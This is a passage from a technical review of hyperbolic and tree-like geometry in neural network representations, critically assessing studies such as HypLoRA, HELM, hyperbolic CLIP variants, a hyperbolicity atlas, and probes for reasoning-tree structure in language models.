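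This theory doesn't depend on which words appear together, so shared properties are a second possible source of tree geometry. Saxe and colleagues also show that the network doesn't always learn broad distinctions first. If intermediate categories such as birds and fish are unusually different from each other, that distinction is the strongest and the network learns it first.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, connect this result to language models. They used artificial sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]" and recorded which words can follow which contexts. The strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. They argue that models trained on next-token prediction also tend to learn stronger patterns first, although they derive the learning speeds for a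 simpler training objective.

Some evidence suggests that real language models learn categories early. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the output vectors of the Pythia models during training. Broad WordNet categories became decodable between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through. The study tested only broad categories, so we can't tell from it whether finer ones came later.

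### Whether the model uses the geometry

Local statistics can produce a layout that is useful for planning, so knowing where a pattern came from doesn't tell us whether a network uses it. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorise which nodes of a graph are neighbours. Even without training on paths, the networks' vectors came to reflect distances between nodes that had never appeared together. In another experiment, the graph was a tree with many long branches from one root, and the networks were also trained to find the path from the root to a given leaf. They succeeded on leaves whose full paths had not appeared in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the geometry makes this possible by turning a long chain of lookups into something closer to a single step of navigation.

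Nava and Wyart explain the geometry of vectors that are fixed for each word, and their predictions fit the middle layers of language models much less well. Activations can also pick up geometry from a single prompt. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) assigns unrelated words to the points of a grid or ring and shows a model a long sequence in which each word is followed by one of its neighbours. The activations gradually take on the shape of the grid or ring.

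Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced this effect in four open models in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, but found that the models made little use of the geometry. The models could continue a sequence directly, but struggled when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to answer afterwards, even though the geometry was just as clear. In another task, the models had to infer a rule such as "move two squares down" from examples. The best accuracy was about 40 percent on a small grid, but some models exceeded 75 percent when the prompt listed each word's coordinates.

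*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) found more evidence that models use the structure, in a task with two competing graphs. Copying late-layer activations from one run into another transferred the model's preference for one graph almost completely. The two studies are compatible if models use the structure to predict the next word but have trouble applying it to a different task.

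### Steps that tend to occur together

The dinner tree has the same shape as the organism tree, so the same calculation applies. Suppose that the parts of a dinner appear together in recipes less often the further apart they are in the goal tree, and that the rate follows the same curve as for the organisms. Vectors built from these co-occurrence counts would then have an axis with eigenvalue 2.71 that separates the water from the sauce, followed by two that separate the actions within each subgoal. A network could therefore learn this geometry from recipes without doing any planning.

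*Integrating Deep Event-Level and Script-Level Information for Script Event Prediction* (2021) describes how, in 2008, Chambers and Jurafsky used the same statistic, pointwise mutual information, to judge whether two events belong to the same story. Its value doesn't depend on the order of the events, so it can't show that someone fills a pot in order to boil water. *Causal Inference of Script Knowledge* (2020) compares it with a causal measure of which earlier event best explains a later one.

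The order of actions can also produce an axis that appears to represent subgoals. Suppose a cook fills the pot, turns on the stove, chops the tomatoes and crushes the garlic, in that order. If the association between two actions depends only on the number of steps between them, again following the fitted curve, the strongest axis gives all four actions the same sign. The next axis gives them values in the ratio 1, 0.54, −0.54 and −1, which separates heating the water from making the sauce, although the calculation contains no subgoals. If the cook switched back and forth between the two tasks, the axis expected from timing would differ from the one expected from subgoals.

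For an agent, the nearest equivalent of word counts is the successor representation, which records how often the agent can expect to visit one state after starting from another. *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (2017) shows that the eigenvectors of the successor representation match, up to scaling, those of a matrix that describes which states are connected. Researchers use these eigenvectors to choose subgoals for agents, but the eigenvectors exist even for an agent that moves at random. They also don't always lead to the subgoals a person would choose. In *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the first behaviours discovered this way did not lead to bottlenecks, such as the doorways between rooms.

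Researchers could test whether a model's activations reflect a plan or only word statistics by giving the model an unfamiliar grouping of actions. In an invented game, filling the pot and chopping the tomatoes might together open a door, while turning on the stove and crushing the garlic might together light a lamp. Ordinary recipes would still associate the pot with the stove, so if the activations grouped the pot with the tomatoes instead, they would have to reflect the game's rules. The prompt should state each rule only once and list the actions in mixed order, because repeatedly putting the same actions side by side could create the grouping by itself.

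## Measuring hyperbolic geometry and building it in

Some researchers train networks in hyperbolic space, which leaves open whether the networks use that geometry. Others look for hyperbolic geometry in networks trained without it. They measure how tree-like the distances between a network's vectors are, usually with four-point hyperbolicity (δ), which needs no labelled tree. Both groups report success, but the gains from built-in curvature have simpler explanations, and random vectors can look as tree-like as a language model's vectors.

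### Poincaré embeddings

Maximilian Nickel and Douwe Kiela made hyperbolic space popular in machine learning in 2017 by placing words in the Poincaré ball. Their training data were pairs of nouns from WordNet in which the second is a more general term for the first, such as "dog" and "animal". For a pair (*u*, *v*), training reduces the loss

−log( *e*^(−d(*u*,*v*)) / Σ *e*^(−d(*u*,*v*′)) ),

where d is hyperbolic distance and the sum runs over *v* and a random sample of nouns unrelated to *u*. The loss falls when "dog" moves towards "animal" or away from "fern". Nothing in it says which word is more general. General words still tend to end up near the centre, because "animal" must be close to many words that have to stay away from each other.

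Five-dimensional Poincaré vectors reproduced WordNet's noun hierarchy far better than 200-dimensional flat vectors. The training data contained the hierarchy, so the result shows that hyperbolic space can hold a tree, but it is little evidence of whether a network trained on ordinary text would build one. Flat space can also do better than this comparison suggests. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and Benton in which high-dimensional flat vectors were competitive with hyperbolic ones at representing trees like WordNet's.

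### Fine-tuning through hyperbolic space

Yang, B B and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, built hyperbolic geometry into existing language models. Their method, HypLoRA, modifies LoRA, which adapts a model to a new task with little computation. LoRA leaves a layer's large weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains two small matrices, *A* and *B*, so that an input *x* produces *Wx* + *BAx*. HypLoRA maps *x* into hyperbolic space, applies *BA* there and maps the result back before adding it to *Wx*.

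They compared the two methods, along with a LoRA variant called DoRA, on four sets of arithmetic problems. The table gives accuracy over all the problems:

| Model | LoRA | DoRA | HypLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 43.7% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 68.6% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 71.9% | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 73.7% | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% | 82.5% | 88.3% |

HypLoRA's gains over LoRA are large for the newest models and negligible for the oldest. For LLaMA-7B, the paper also lists a previously published LoRA score of 44.6 percent, slightly above HypLoRA's. On commonsense questions, HypLoRA beat LoRA by 1.8 to 4 points in the three models tested.

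Do these gains come from hyperbolic geometry? With the mappings that the paper gives, and curvature −1/*K*, the hyperbolic update points in exactly the same direction as *BAx*. Only its length is different:

√*K* · arsinh( ‖*BAx*‖ · sinh(‖*x*‖/√*K*) / ‖*x*‖ ).

If *K* is 1 and *BAx* is short, an input of length 1 gets an update about 18 percent longer than LoRA's, and an input of length 2 gets one about 81 percent longer. For short inputs, Yang and colleagues derive an approximation in which the extra part is ‖*x*‖²/(6*K*) times *BAx*. They argue that this extra part helps because more specific words have longer vectors and so get more emphasis.

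But a flat method could multiply *BAx* by the same factor, and the network would compute the same thing. The results are therefore evidence that scaling updates by the length of the input can help, whether or not anything in the model is arranged as a tree. The best comparison would be LoRA with a trainable version of this factor. Tuning may also contribute, since HypLoRA has an extra setting, the curvature. On Gemma3-4B, changing the starting value of *K* from 0.5 to 1 reduced accuracy from 77.8 to 75.8 percent, a drop about half as large as HypLoRA's advantage over LoRA.

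### Language models trained in hyperbolic space

*HELM* (He, Anand and colleagues, 2025) trained language models from scratch with every layer in hyperbolic space. The largest has a billion parameters. In two of the three models, most layers contain several small subnetworks called "experts", each with its own curvature. Only a few experts process each token. Patil and colleagues describe these experts as specialising in different levels of a hierarchy.

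For each hyperbolic model, He and colleagues trained a flat one of the same size on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia, using the architecture of either Llama or DeepSeek-V3. They then averaged accuracy over five multiple-choice tests:

| Size and flat architecture | Flat | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 115 million parameters, Llama | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| 120 million parameters, DeepSeek-V3 | 22.8% | 24.2% |
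| 1 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3 | 23.9% | 24.9% |

The HELM abstract describes these as consistent gains of up to 4 percent and attributes better reasoning to hyperbolic geometry. That 4 percent matches the largest gap on a single test, 27.4 against 23.4 percent on OpenBookQA. However, four of the tests normally offer four answers per question and the fifth offers five, so random guessing would average 24 percent. All three flat models score below that, and the best hyperbolic model is less than a point above it. Near this level, a model can gain or lose a point or two just by favoring an answer letter that happens to be correct more or less often than the others.

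The test of the experts has the same problem. A version in which all experts had the same curvature averaged 23.7 percent, compared with 24.2 percent for the version with different curvatures, but both scores are too close to guessing for the difference to show that the experts specialise. HELM does show that researchers can train a hyperbolic language model with a billion parameters, although training it took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as training a flat one. To find out whether the curvature helps, researchers would need to train both kinds of model until both score clearly better than guessing.

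### Hyperbolic models that stay nearly flat

Curvature hardly affects a network whose vectors stay near the centre of hyperbolic space. Kim and colleagues checked whether the vectors stay near the centre in seven published versions of MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP. These three models resemble CLIP, but they place images and captions in a shared hyperbolic space, which is meant to put general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out.

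The effect of curvature −*c* on a vector of length ρ in the model's coordinates depends on *u* = √*c* · ρ. At that radius, curvature stretches distances around the centre by a factor of *u*/arsinh(*u*) compared with flat space. The stretch is 13.5 percent at *u* = 1 and 10 percent at *u* = 0.84. The largest *u* that Kim and colleagues found was 0.37, where the stretch is only 2.2 percent.

The published models had a built-in minimum of 0.1 for *c*. To test whether this minimum was the problem, Kim and colleagues retrained the models with a minimum of 0.001. In the medium-sized HyCoCLIP, *c* fell about tenfold, to about 0.009, while the average vector length grew from 0.64 to 2.02, so *u* stayed at about 0.2. The model became slightly better at matching images with captions, by 0.7 to 1.6 points, and its accuracy at classifying images barely changed.

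Part of the reason is how these models learn hierarchy. Each general concept has a cone, and training penalises the model when a more specific item falls outside it. Cones are wider near the centre. In MERU and HyCoCLIP, the angle between a cone's axis and its edge is arcsin(0.2/*u*), which reaches its maximum of 90° when *u* falls to 0.2. The network can therefore avoid penalties by lowering the curvature until the cones are wide open, without learning which concepts are more general. In six training runs, the cone penalty pushed the curvature down. When Kim and colleagues removed the penalty, the curvature still fell, but more slowly, so there must be at least one other cause.

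They also tested directly for the intended order, using 100 pairs, each made up of a specific category and a more general one. If the models had learned this order, the specific category would have the longer vector more often in true pairs than in randomly matched ones. None of the published hyperbolic models showed a detectable difference, but the test was not very sensitive. It had only an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 13.5 percentage points. A separate analysis found that MERU had a weak tendency to give specific categories longer vectors than general ones in the same branch.

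Distances in the hyperbolic models matched WordNet better than distances in CLIP, with a correlation of 0.49 for the medium-sized MERU and 0.37 for the corresponding CLIP. But nearly all the match came from the angles between vectors. Differences in their lengths explained at most another 0.3 percent of the variation, though this comparison covered only categories at the same level of the taxonomy.

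Kim and colleagues studied only image-and-caption models. HELM fixes its overall curvature at −1, so this value can't collapse in the same way, but short vectors would have the same effect. Anyone who credits a hyperbolic model's success to its curvature should therefore also report *u*.

### Why random vectors look like trees

Measurements on ordinary models motivated HypLoRA. Yang and colleagues calculated δ_rel, using the doubled convention, for the vectors that a model assigns to a prompt's tokens before its first layer. The averages were between 0.06 and 0.08 for LLaMA3-8B, and between 0.11 and 0.12 for Gemma-7B. A perfect tree scores 0, and their reference value for a sphere was 0.99, so they concluded that the vectors have a strong tree-like structure.

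The sphere is a misleading reference for the token vectors because Yang and colleagues measured distances on the sphere along its surface but distances between token vectors in a straight line. Straight-line distances cannot give a doubled δ_rel above 0.586.

A more serious problem is that equally distant points have a δ of 0, and random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost equally distant. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the distances in *d* dimensions vary by a fraction of about 1/√(2*d*), or 1.6 percent in 2,048 dimensions. Seven such vectors typically have a δ_rel of about 0.02 without doubling. By this measure, they are more tree-like than the exact squared-distance embedding of the dinner tree, which has a δ_rel of 0.037.

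We can estimate what random vectors would score in the HypLoRA measurements. Suppose a prompt has about 100 tokens and we take the largest δ from 1,000 random sets of four:

| Dimensions over which the vectors spread evenly | Doubled δ_rel of random vectors |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | about 0.04 |
| 1,000 | about 0.08 |
| 500 | about 0.11 |

LLaMA3-8B's token vectors have 4,096 coordinates, but they spread more in some directions than in others, which has much the same effect as having fewer dimensions. The published values are therefore about what we would expect from random vectors with a moderately uneven spread.

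Yang and colleagues tested δ on known structures by using a small neural network to turn several graphs into vectors. Graphs with higher δ tended to produce vectors with higher δ. This suggests that trees can produce low values, but other arrangements can produce them too.

They also found that common words such as "to" and "that" have shorter vectors than words like "apple" and "dog", and interpreted this as a hierarchy from abstract to specific. But "to" and "that" are not categories that include apples or dogs. "Fruit" and "animal" are, and their vectors are somewhat shorter on average than those of "apple" and "dog", but they are also more common in the texts studied, so frequency could explain both patterns.

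He et al. justify HELM with a different measure, Ricci curvature. They link each token's final-layer vector to its nearest neighbours. The curvature between two tokens is negative if their neighbourhoods are further apart than the tokens themselves, as in a branching tree. Most values were negative in the language models they examined. However, sparse graphs with randomly placed links also tend to have negative curvature because they contain few short loops, so this result also needs a comparison with random vectors.

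### An atlas with impossible values

The largest set of measurements is the hyperbolicity atlas that Yang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind HypLoRA, published in September 2026. They ran 2,748 prompts through ten models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families. For each prompt and layer, they estimated δ_rel from 2,000 sets of four tokens, for a total of 818,904 measurements. The medians for the basic version of Qwen2.5-7B were:

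| Type of prompt | Before the first layer | Middle layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| Programming | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| Resolving pronouns | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| Truthfulness | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of tokens is far from a tree in the middle layers and becomes more tree-like in the last ones. They suggest that the middle layers represent many kinds of relation at once, and that the last layers compress these into what the model needs to predict the next token. Training affected the results more than model size did. On programming prompts, a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for code had a last-layer median of 0.438, far below the basic version's 0.676.

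These numbers can't come from the formula in the paper, which divides δ, not 2δ, by the largest straight-line distance. We can prove this with Ptolemy's inequality. For any four points, let the three sums from the definition of δ be *p* + *p*′, *q* + *q*′ and *r* + *r*′, from largest to smallest. Then 2δ is the difference between the first two sums.

1. Ptolemy's inequality holds for any four points in flat space and gives *pp*′ ≤ *qq*′ + *rr*′.
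2. The product of two numbers is at most the square of half their sum. Since *r* + *r*′ is no larger than *q* + *q*′, both *qq*′ and *rr*′ are at most (*q* + *q*′)²/4. Therefore *pp*′ ≤ (*q* + *q*′)²/2, so *q* + *q*′ is at least √(2*pp*′).
3. It follows that 2δ ≤ *p* + *p*′ − √(2*pp*′). If *p* and *p*′ both equal the largest distance *D*, the right-hand side is (2 − √2)*D*.
4. Unequal *p* and *p*′ can't give a higher value. By the triangle inequality, *q* + *q*′ is at least as long as the longer of the two, so 2δ is at most the shorter one. If the shorter is less than half of the longer, 2δ is below *D*/2. Otherwise, the limit in step 3 is highest when *p* and *p*′ are equal.

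So δ/*D* can't exceed 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293, in any number of dimensions. The corners of a square reach this limit. Every median in the table is above it, and the lowest is 0.310.

Even if the published values are doubled, as in the HypLoRA paper, the limit would be 0.586, which would allow the last-layer value for mathematics but not the other three, and certainly not 0.995. A doubled value can be near 1 when distances are measured along a curved surface. For example, four evenly spaced points on a sphere's equator give exactly 1. But the atlas's method and limitations sections both specify Euclidean distances and division by the diameter.

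Until we know how Yang and colleagues calculated the values, we can't use them to compare layers. If each value is some increasing function of the true δ_rel, then the last layers are more tree-like than the middle ones. But an error in the calculation could affect some layers more than others. The contrast between the basic and code-specialised models may be more robust, because it also appeared on code that the models wrote themselves, and there it persisted when Yang and colleagues measured distances in three other ways. The two models probably arrange code differently, but we can't be sure that they differ in how tree-like their arrangements are.

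### What would make a low δ informative

The most important control is a set of random vectors with the same average and the same spread in every direction as the network's vectors. The control must also use the same number of points and sampled sets, because δ is the maximum over those sets and tends to grow as researchers check more of them. For random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, a typical set of four gives a δ_rel of about 0.006, but the highest of 2,000 sets gives about 0.03. Only a δ_rel clearly below that of the matched random vectors would suggest a tree.

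It is also useful to compare the trained network with an untrained one that reads the same prompts. Yang and colleagues mention this comparison for one architecture and two types of prompt, and consider it initial evidence that their measurements depend on what the network has learned.

A single distant vector can also make δ_rel misleadingly low. Suppose one token's vector is 100 times as far from the others as they are from each other. The largest distance is then so great that δ_rel can't exceed about 0.005, however the other tokens are arranged. Researchers should check whether δ_rel stays low when the most distant vectors are removed.

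A star also has a δ of 0, so detecting a tree with subgoals requires the smallest of the three sums, which is not used to calculate δ. For the four actions in the dinner tree, the sums are 4, 8 and 8. Half the gap between the smallest sum and the other two is 2, which is the tree distance between the two subgoals. For four equally distant points, all three sums are the same, so the gap is 0.

This suggests a better test, which divides the gap between the two largest sums for each set of four points by the gap between the largest and smallest sums. The ratio is 0 for a tree with a real branch, even for the four dinner actions in a squared-distance embedding. For random vectors, it averages about one half in any number of dimensions.

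Even if a network passes these tests, the tree detected in a prompt's tokens might reflect the prompt's grammar rather than a plan. To find out which, researchers could reconstruct the tree from the distances and check whether it follows an unfamiliar grouping of actions, as in the invented game with the door and the lamp.

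## Trees of reasoning steps in language models

A language model can learn grammar and taxonomies from its training text, but it has to work out the structure of each new proof or route. Trees of reasoning steps are therefore more like plans than the trees in earlier sections are. In 2026, several groups probed language models for this structure in route-finding puzzles, logic, arithmetic and code. They found good evidence that models encode how deep in a problem a step lies, but much weaker evidence that models encode which branch it belongs to.

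### Finding routes through a small tree

Dawes and colleagues tested their H-probes mainly on the path-finding task mentioned at the start. Each prompt contains a text drawing of a binary tree with three or seven numbered nodes. In half of the 1,000 problems, the model has to find the shortest path from one node to another. The other half add a second leg, from that node to a third. After reasoning about the problem, the model writes a final line listing the numbers along the route.

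Dawes and colleagues took the activation at each number in the final line. They kept only the ten directions in which these activations vary most, known as principal components, which capture about 90 percent of the variation in most layers. Within those ten, the distance probe uses between two and five dimensions and matches ordinary distance, rather than squared distance, to tree distance. The depth probe uses a single direction. The table gives each model's best layer, with five dimensions for the distance probe:

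| Model | Routes exactly right | Mean squared error for distance | Correlation for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, 1.5 billion parameters | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning model, 7 billion | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning model, 14 billion | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Chat model, 14 billion | 17.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

The number of dimensions made little difference, and probes fitted to five separate parts of the training data found similar subspaces. The distance probe also worked well on trees of depth 3 and 4, which were not in its training data. The depth probe transferred less well, with a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3. Both probes did better than a control with shuffled nodes. Dawes and colleagues conclude that models represent hierarchy geometrically in the reasoning process.

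### Tree distance or position in the answer

The distance probe might be detecting each node's position in the answer rather than a tree. If the seven nodes were those of the dinner tree, the shortest path from the stove to the tomatoes would be stove, water, dinner, sauce, tomatoes. The stove and the tomatoes are 4 apart in the tree and also 4 places apart in the answer. The two distances match for every pair of nodes on a shortest path, so a probe could get all the tree distances on that path right from position alone. Such a path also has no branches, so its distances fit a straight line perfectly.

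Only two-leg routes that double back can distinguish tree distance from distance in the sequence. For example, the route from the pot to the dinner and then to the stove is pot, water, dinner, water, stove. The pot and the stove are 4 places apart in this sequence but only 2 steps apart in the tree.

From the mix of routes in the study, we calculate that tree distance equals the gap in the line for about 73 percent of pairs in correct answers. If all pairs count equally, the best possible prediction from the gap alone has a mean squared error of about 0.62, so the largest model's 0.40 would show that its probe captures more than position. But Dawes and colleagues gave rarer distances more weight in training. If the distances 1 to 4 each get the same total weight and repeated nodes don't count, the error from the gap alone drops to about 0.33. We therefore can't tell from the published error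 whether the probe captures more than position unless we know how they weighted it.

Dawes and colleagues report no control for position in the main text or the appendices. Their shuffled control doesn't separate tree distance from position, because shuffling also destroys the match between them. Position could also explain some of the other evidence. The probes did better on routes that the model got right, which Dawes and colleagues take as a sign that the hierarchy matters for the task. But a probe that used only position would also do worse on wrong routes, where neighbouring numbers need not be neighbours in the tree. It would also transfer to deeper trees, since the match between gap in position and tree distance holds in trees of any size.

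The paper also shows selected routes that visit a node twice, with the two visits close together in the probe's subspace. Their positions in the answer don't explain this, but both visits use the same number, which alone could make their activations similar. A better test would compare pairs of different nodes that are equally far apart in the answer but at different tree distances. The existing data should be enough for this test, since about 59 percent of pairs three places apart are at tree distance 3 and 41 percent are at tree distance 1.

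### What happens when the subspace is removed

Dawes and colleagues next removed the six directions that the two probes had found, five for distance and one for depth. In the largest reasoning model, this greatly reduced accuracy on routes it had previously got right. Removing the six strongest directions of variation in the model's whole chain of thought reduced accuracy by about the same amount, and removing the six strongest directions at the node numbers reduced it slightly more.

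These comparisons show that the probes' subspace matters to the model, but not that it matters because it contains a tree. By design, the subspace lies within the ten directions along which activations at the node numbers vary most. Removing a random six-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space would eliminate only about 0.1 percent of the variation on average. A fairer control would remove six random directions from within the same ten.

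When Dawes and colleagues kept 50 principal components instead of ten, the probes recovered the tree better, but removing the directions they found changed the model's output much less. They suggest that larger subspaces mix task-relevant structure with noise. But we would also expect this result if removal changed the output mainly by deleting strong directions, whatever those directions encode.

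### Arithmetic problems and HiBench

The same study includes a more natural test on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Two 14-billion-parameter models solved 400 problems in writing. Another language model then labeled which earlier steps each step depended on, producing a reasoning graph for every solution.

In the reasoning model, the best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth, so the probes explained about 8 and 24 percent of the variation. The chat model's correlations were 0.26 and 0.52. Step order is a concern here too, because later steps in a solution tend to be deeper in its graph. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, find that the steps of mathematical reasoning occupy separate subspaces in a fixed order, even in models without reasoning training. A probe could therefore partly predict depth by recognising the step number.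 Dawes and colleagues suggest that depth was easier to read in the chat model because its graphs were shorter and more like chains.

They again removed the probes' directions and counted how many previously correct answers the models lost. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of problems:

| Removed from the activations | Reasoning model, of 364 correct | Chat model, of 305 correct |
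|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 10 (2.75%) | 19 (6.23%) |
| Depth direction | 11 (3.02%) | 56 (18.36%) |
| Distance subspace | 20 (5.49%) | 103 (33.77%) |
| Both | 16 (4.40%) | 119 (39.02%) |

The reasoning model solved only ten fewer problems with the distance subspace removed than with a random one removed. With depth removed as well, it solved four more, so differences of this size may be chance. The chat model's drops in problems solved are far too large to be chance, but the random subspace is again a weak comparison. Dawes and colleagues think the chat model is more fragile and don't take its larger drops as evidence that it represents hierarchy more strongly.

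The results on HiBench, a set of questions about hierarchies, are mixed. On questions about leaves and common ancestors, the correlation was 0.91 for depth but only 0.37 for distance. The ablation was informative only for common ancestors, where the model had answered 33 of 82 questions correctly. Removing the probes' subspace left 17 of those 33 answers correct, compared with 24 for a random subspace. But removing the probes' subspace also corrected 16 wrong answers, so the total stayed at 33. If the model relied on a tree in this subspace, we would expect removing the subspace to lower the total.

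The H-probe results support the claim that depth can be decoded, at least on HiBench. They support the same claim about tree distances only if position can be ruled out as an explanation. The ablations show that the models use the directions the probes found, but not that the models use a tree.

### Depth in reasoning graphs

Zhong and colleagues avoid the problem of answer position by showing the model one statement at a time. Their main benchmark, ProofWriter, consists of short sets of facts and rules. In one example, Fiona is cold, cold people are green, and green people are young. The chain continues through "smart" to "red", and being both green and red makes Fiona nice. Each statement, such as "Fiona is red", comes right after the facts and rules, so its position can't reveal its place in the proof.

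Of the three linear probes, the depth probe learns to put statements in the right order, the distance probe predicts the length of the longest path between two statements, and the adjacency probe predicts whether an edge links them. In Qwen3-14B, all three did best around layer 25 of 40. Depth was easiest to read in earlier layers for shallow statements and in later layers for deep ones. The probes generally did better on larger Qwen3 models.

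The probes clearly beat all the baselines. Without the facts and rules, they still had a little success, probably because some statements are typical of early or late steps. Simple word features did worse, and with shuffled labels there was almost no success. The main result therefore depends on how the model relates a statement to the rules.

A probe could partly predict depth even if the model doesn't represent the proof. Facts such as "Fiona is cold" appear word for word in the input, while conclusions usually don't. The model may also assign lower probability to conclusions that take more steps. Comparing statements to which the model assigns equal probability would help separate the effect of depth from that of probability.

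Zhong and colleagues also combined the three probes to reconstruct whole graphs. They used predicted depth to set the direction of each edge and the other two probes to decide which edges to draw. Reconstruction also worked best in the middle layers. In an example from an earlier version of the study, the graph reconstructed at layer 22 contained four of the six true edges. In that version, the reconstructions had higher recall (the share of true edges recovered) than precision (the share of drawn edges that were correct).

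### Why the distance probe says nothing about branches

Zhong and colleagues define no distance between statements on separate branches, so the distance probe's data excludes such pairs. The remaining distances add little information beyond depth. In a tree, the distance between a node and its ancestor is the difference in their depths. In a reasoning graph, the longest path between two statements can be shorter than that difference, but in a simple chain of conclusions the two are always equal. A model that stored only each statement's depth could therefore do very well on this probe without representing any branches.

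The probe's formula also makes it hard to draw conclusions about geometry. It multiplies the absolute difference between two activations in each coordinate by a learned weight and sums the results. If all the weights were positive, this would be a stretched version of the sum-of-differences distance, which can fit any tree exactly. But the weights can be negative, so the result may not behave like a distance.

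The adjacency probe does include pairs on separate branches, but depth alone identifies most of the links here too. The test set contains 6,598 linked pairs with depths up to five levels apart, and 5,425 of them are exactly one level apart. Guessing from depth alone that any two statements one level apart are linked would find 82 percent of the links, and 90 percent of the guesses would be correct. The F1 score, which combines these two percentages, would be 0.86.

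This rule fails on 601 pairs that are one level apart but not linked. The two statements in each pair must be on separate branches, because any path between statements one level apart would be a single edge. Comparing the probe's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on linked pairs at the same depths would directly test whether the model represents branches.

Another limitation, which matters more for plans, is that the input in the main ProofWriter experiment doesn't include the question, so it doesn't specify which conclusion the proof should reach. The model's activations can therefore reflect how a statement follows from the facts, but not how it serves a goal.

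### Correct answers and steering

Zhong and colleagues also applied the probes while models were writing their solutions, after the models had seen the question. At the start, the reconstructed graphs were about equally accurate whether the final answer was right or wrong. As the models wrote more, the graphs improved for correct answers and stayed roughly flat for wrong ones. In a version of Qwen3-4B trained for long reasoning, the graphs improved before the rise in correct answers.

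This pattern might help to detect failing solutions, but it does not show that the graph existed before the model wrote the text. A model that reaches a correct answer usually writes correct intermediate conclusions first, and its activations then reflect those sentences. An earlier version of the study probed activations from before the model started writing. The scores were higher on the 804 problems the model later solved than on the 230 it got wrong, but the two groups overlapped substantially.

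To test for a causal role, Zhong and colleagues changed the activations of Qwen3-4B partway through its solutions. At places where the model had mentioned a statement from the true proof, they made a small change calculated to bring the probes' readings closer to the true graph, then let the model continue. The model solved 47 of 363 problems without steering, and 63, 71 and 73 with three different steering settings.

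This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because damage alone is unlikely to make a model solve more problems. But the researchers calculated the changes from the true proof, so steering gave the model information it may not have had. The gain shows that moving activations in directions found with the probes can help the model, but not that the model normally stores a graph in those directions. Equally large changes towards a wrong graph would show how much of the gain depends on the true one, and steering towards depth alone would show whether branches matter.

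### Flat and hyperbolic probes on chains

Arnav Raj's workshop paper *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* (2026) asks whether curved space suits reasoning better. It uses PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems made from templates, whose solutions are chains of one to five steps. Raj trained flat and hyperbolic probes to predict differences in depth from activations, with five dimensions for each. An accompanying essay, *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, gives these rank correlations for the last layer tested:

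| Model | Flat probe | Hyperbolic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.955 | 0.967 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.488 | 0.967 |

The second model had extra training in reasoning. Its flat probe scored about 0.97 up to layer 21, then 0.842 at layer 23, 0.906 at layer 25 and 0.488 at layer 27. The hyperbolic probe stayed above 0.90 throughout.

A chain fits both flat and hyperbolic space exactly, as Raj points out, so the difference can't come from the shape of the problem. Raj concludes that the reasoning model's own geometry favours hyperbolic decoding. But the map into hyperbolic space is non-linear, and that alone may explain the result. Between layers 25 and 27, the average length of the activations fell by 41 percent, and the reported variance of their lengths roughly tripled. A map that compresses long vectors towards the edge of a ball could make such changes less disruptive.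 We have already seen a flat probe with a simple non-linear function match a hyperbolic one on BERT, and the same comparison would be useful here.

Raj also looked at words that often mark a reasoning step, such as "wait", "so" and "therefore". In the last layer, a hyperbolic probe on these words scored 0.871, against 0.390 for an average over all words. But in layers 19, 23 and 25, the probe scored lower on the marker words than on the average.

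These results support the claim that depth can be decoded, but longer chains also need more text, so text length may explain part of the result. They aren't evidence about trees, because the problems have no branches. Raj also did not test whether changing the activations changes the answers.

### HyperGuide trains the geometry

*HyperGuide* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a search tree in which each node is a problem together with the steps written so far. The geometry comes from a separate small network, the encoder, which is trained to produce it. The encoder takes the language model's activations for one of these partial solutions and maps them to a point in a 64-dimensional Poincaré ball. Training moves partial solutions with more steps further from the starting point and places those that are closer in the search tree closer together.

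Liu and colleagues then tested the encoder on problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems that they had kept out of training. They compared it with a flat version trained in the same way. Guessing would score 50 percent on each test:

| Test | Hyperbolic | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two partial solutions has more steps? | 94.5% | 87.3% |
| Which of two partial solutions is closer to a third? | 88.7% | 78.2% |
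| The same, with partial solutions on different branches | 82.1% | 69.8% |

The encoder can therefore extract the search tree, including its branches, from activations on new problems. But much of this tree is visible in the text. The step numbers show the depth, and partial solutions that separated recently begin with many of the same sentences. Comparing this encoder with one trained only on simple measures of shared text would show how much the activations add.

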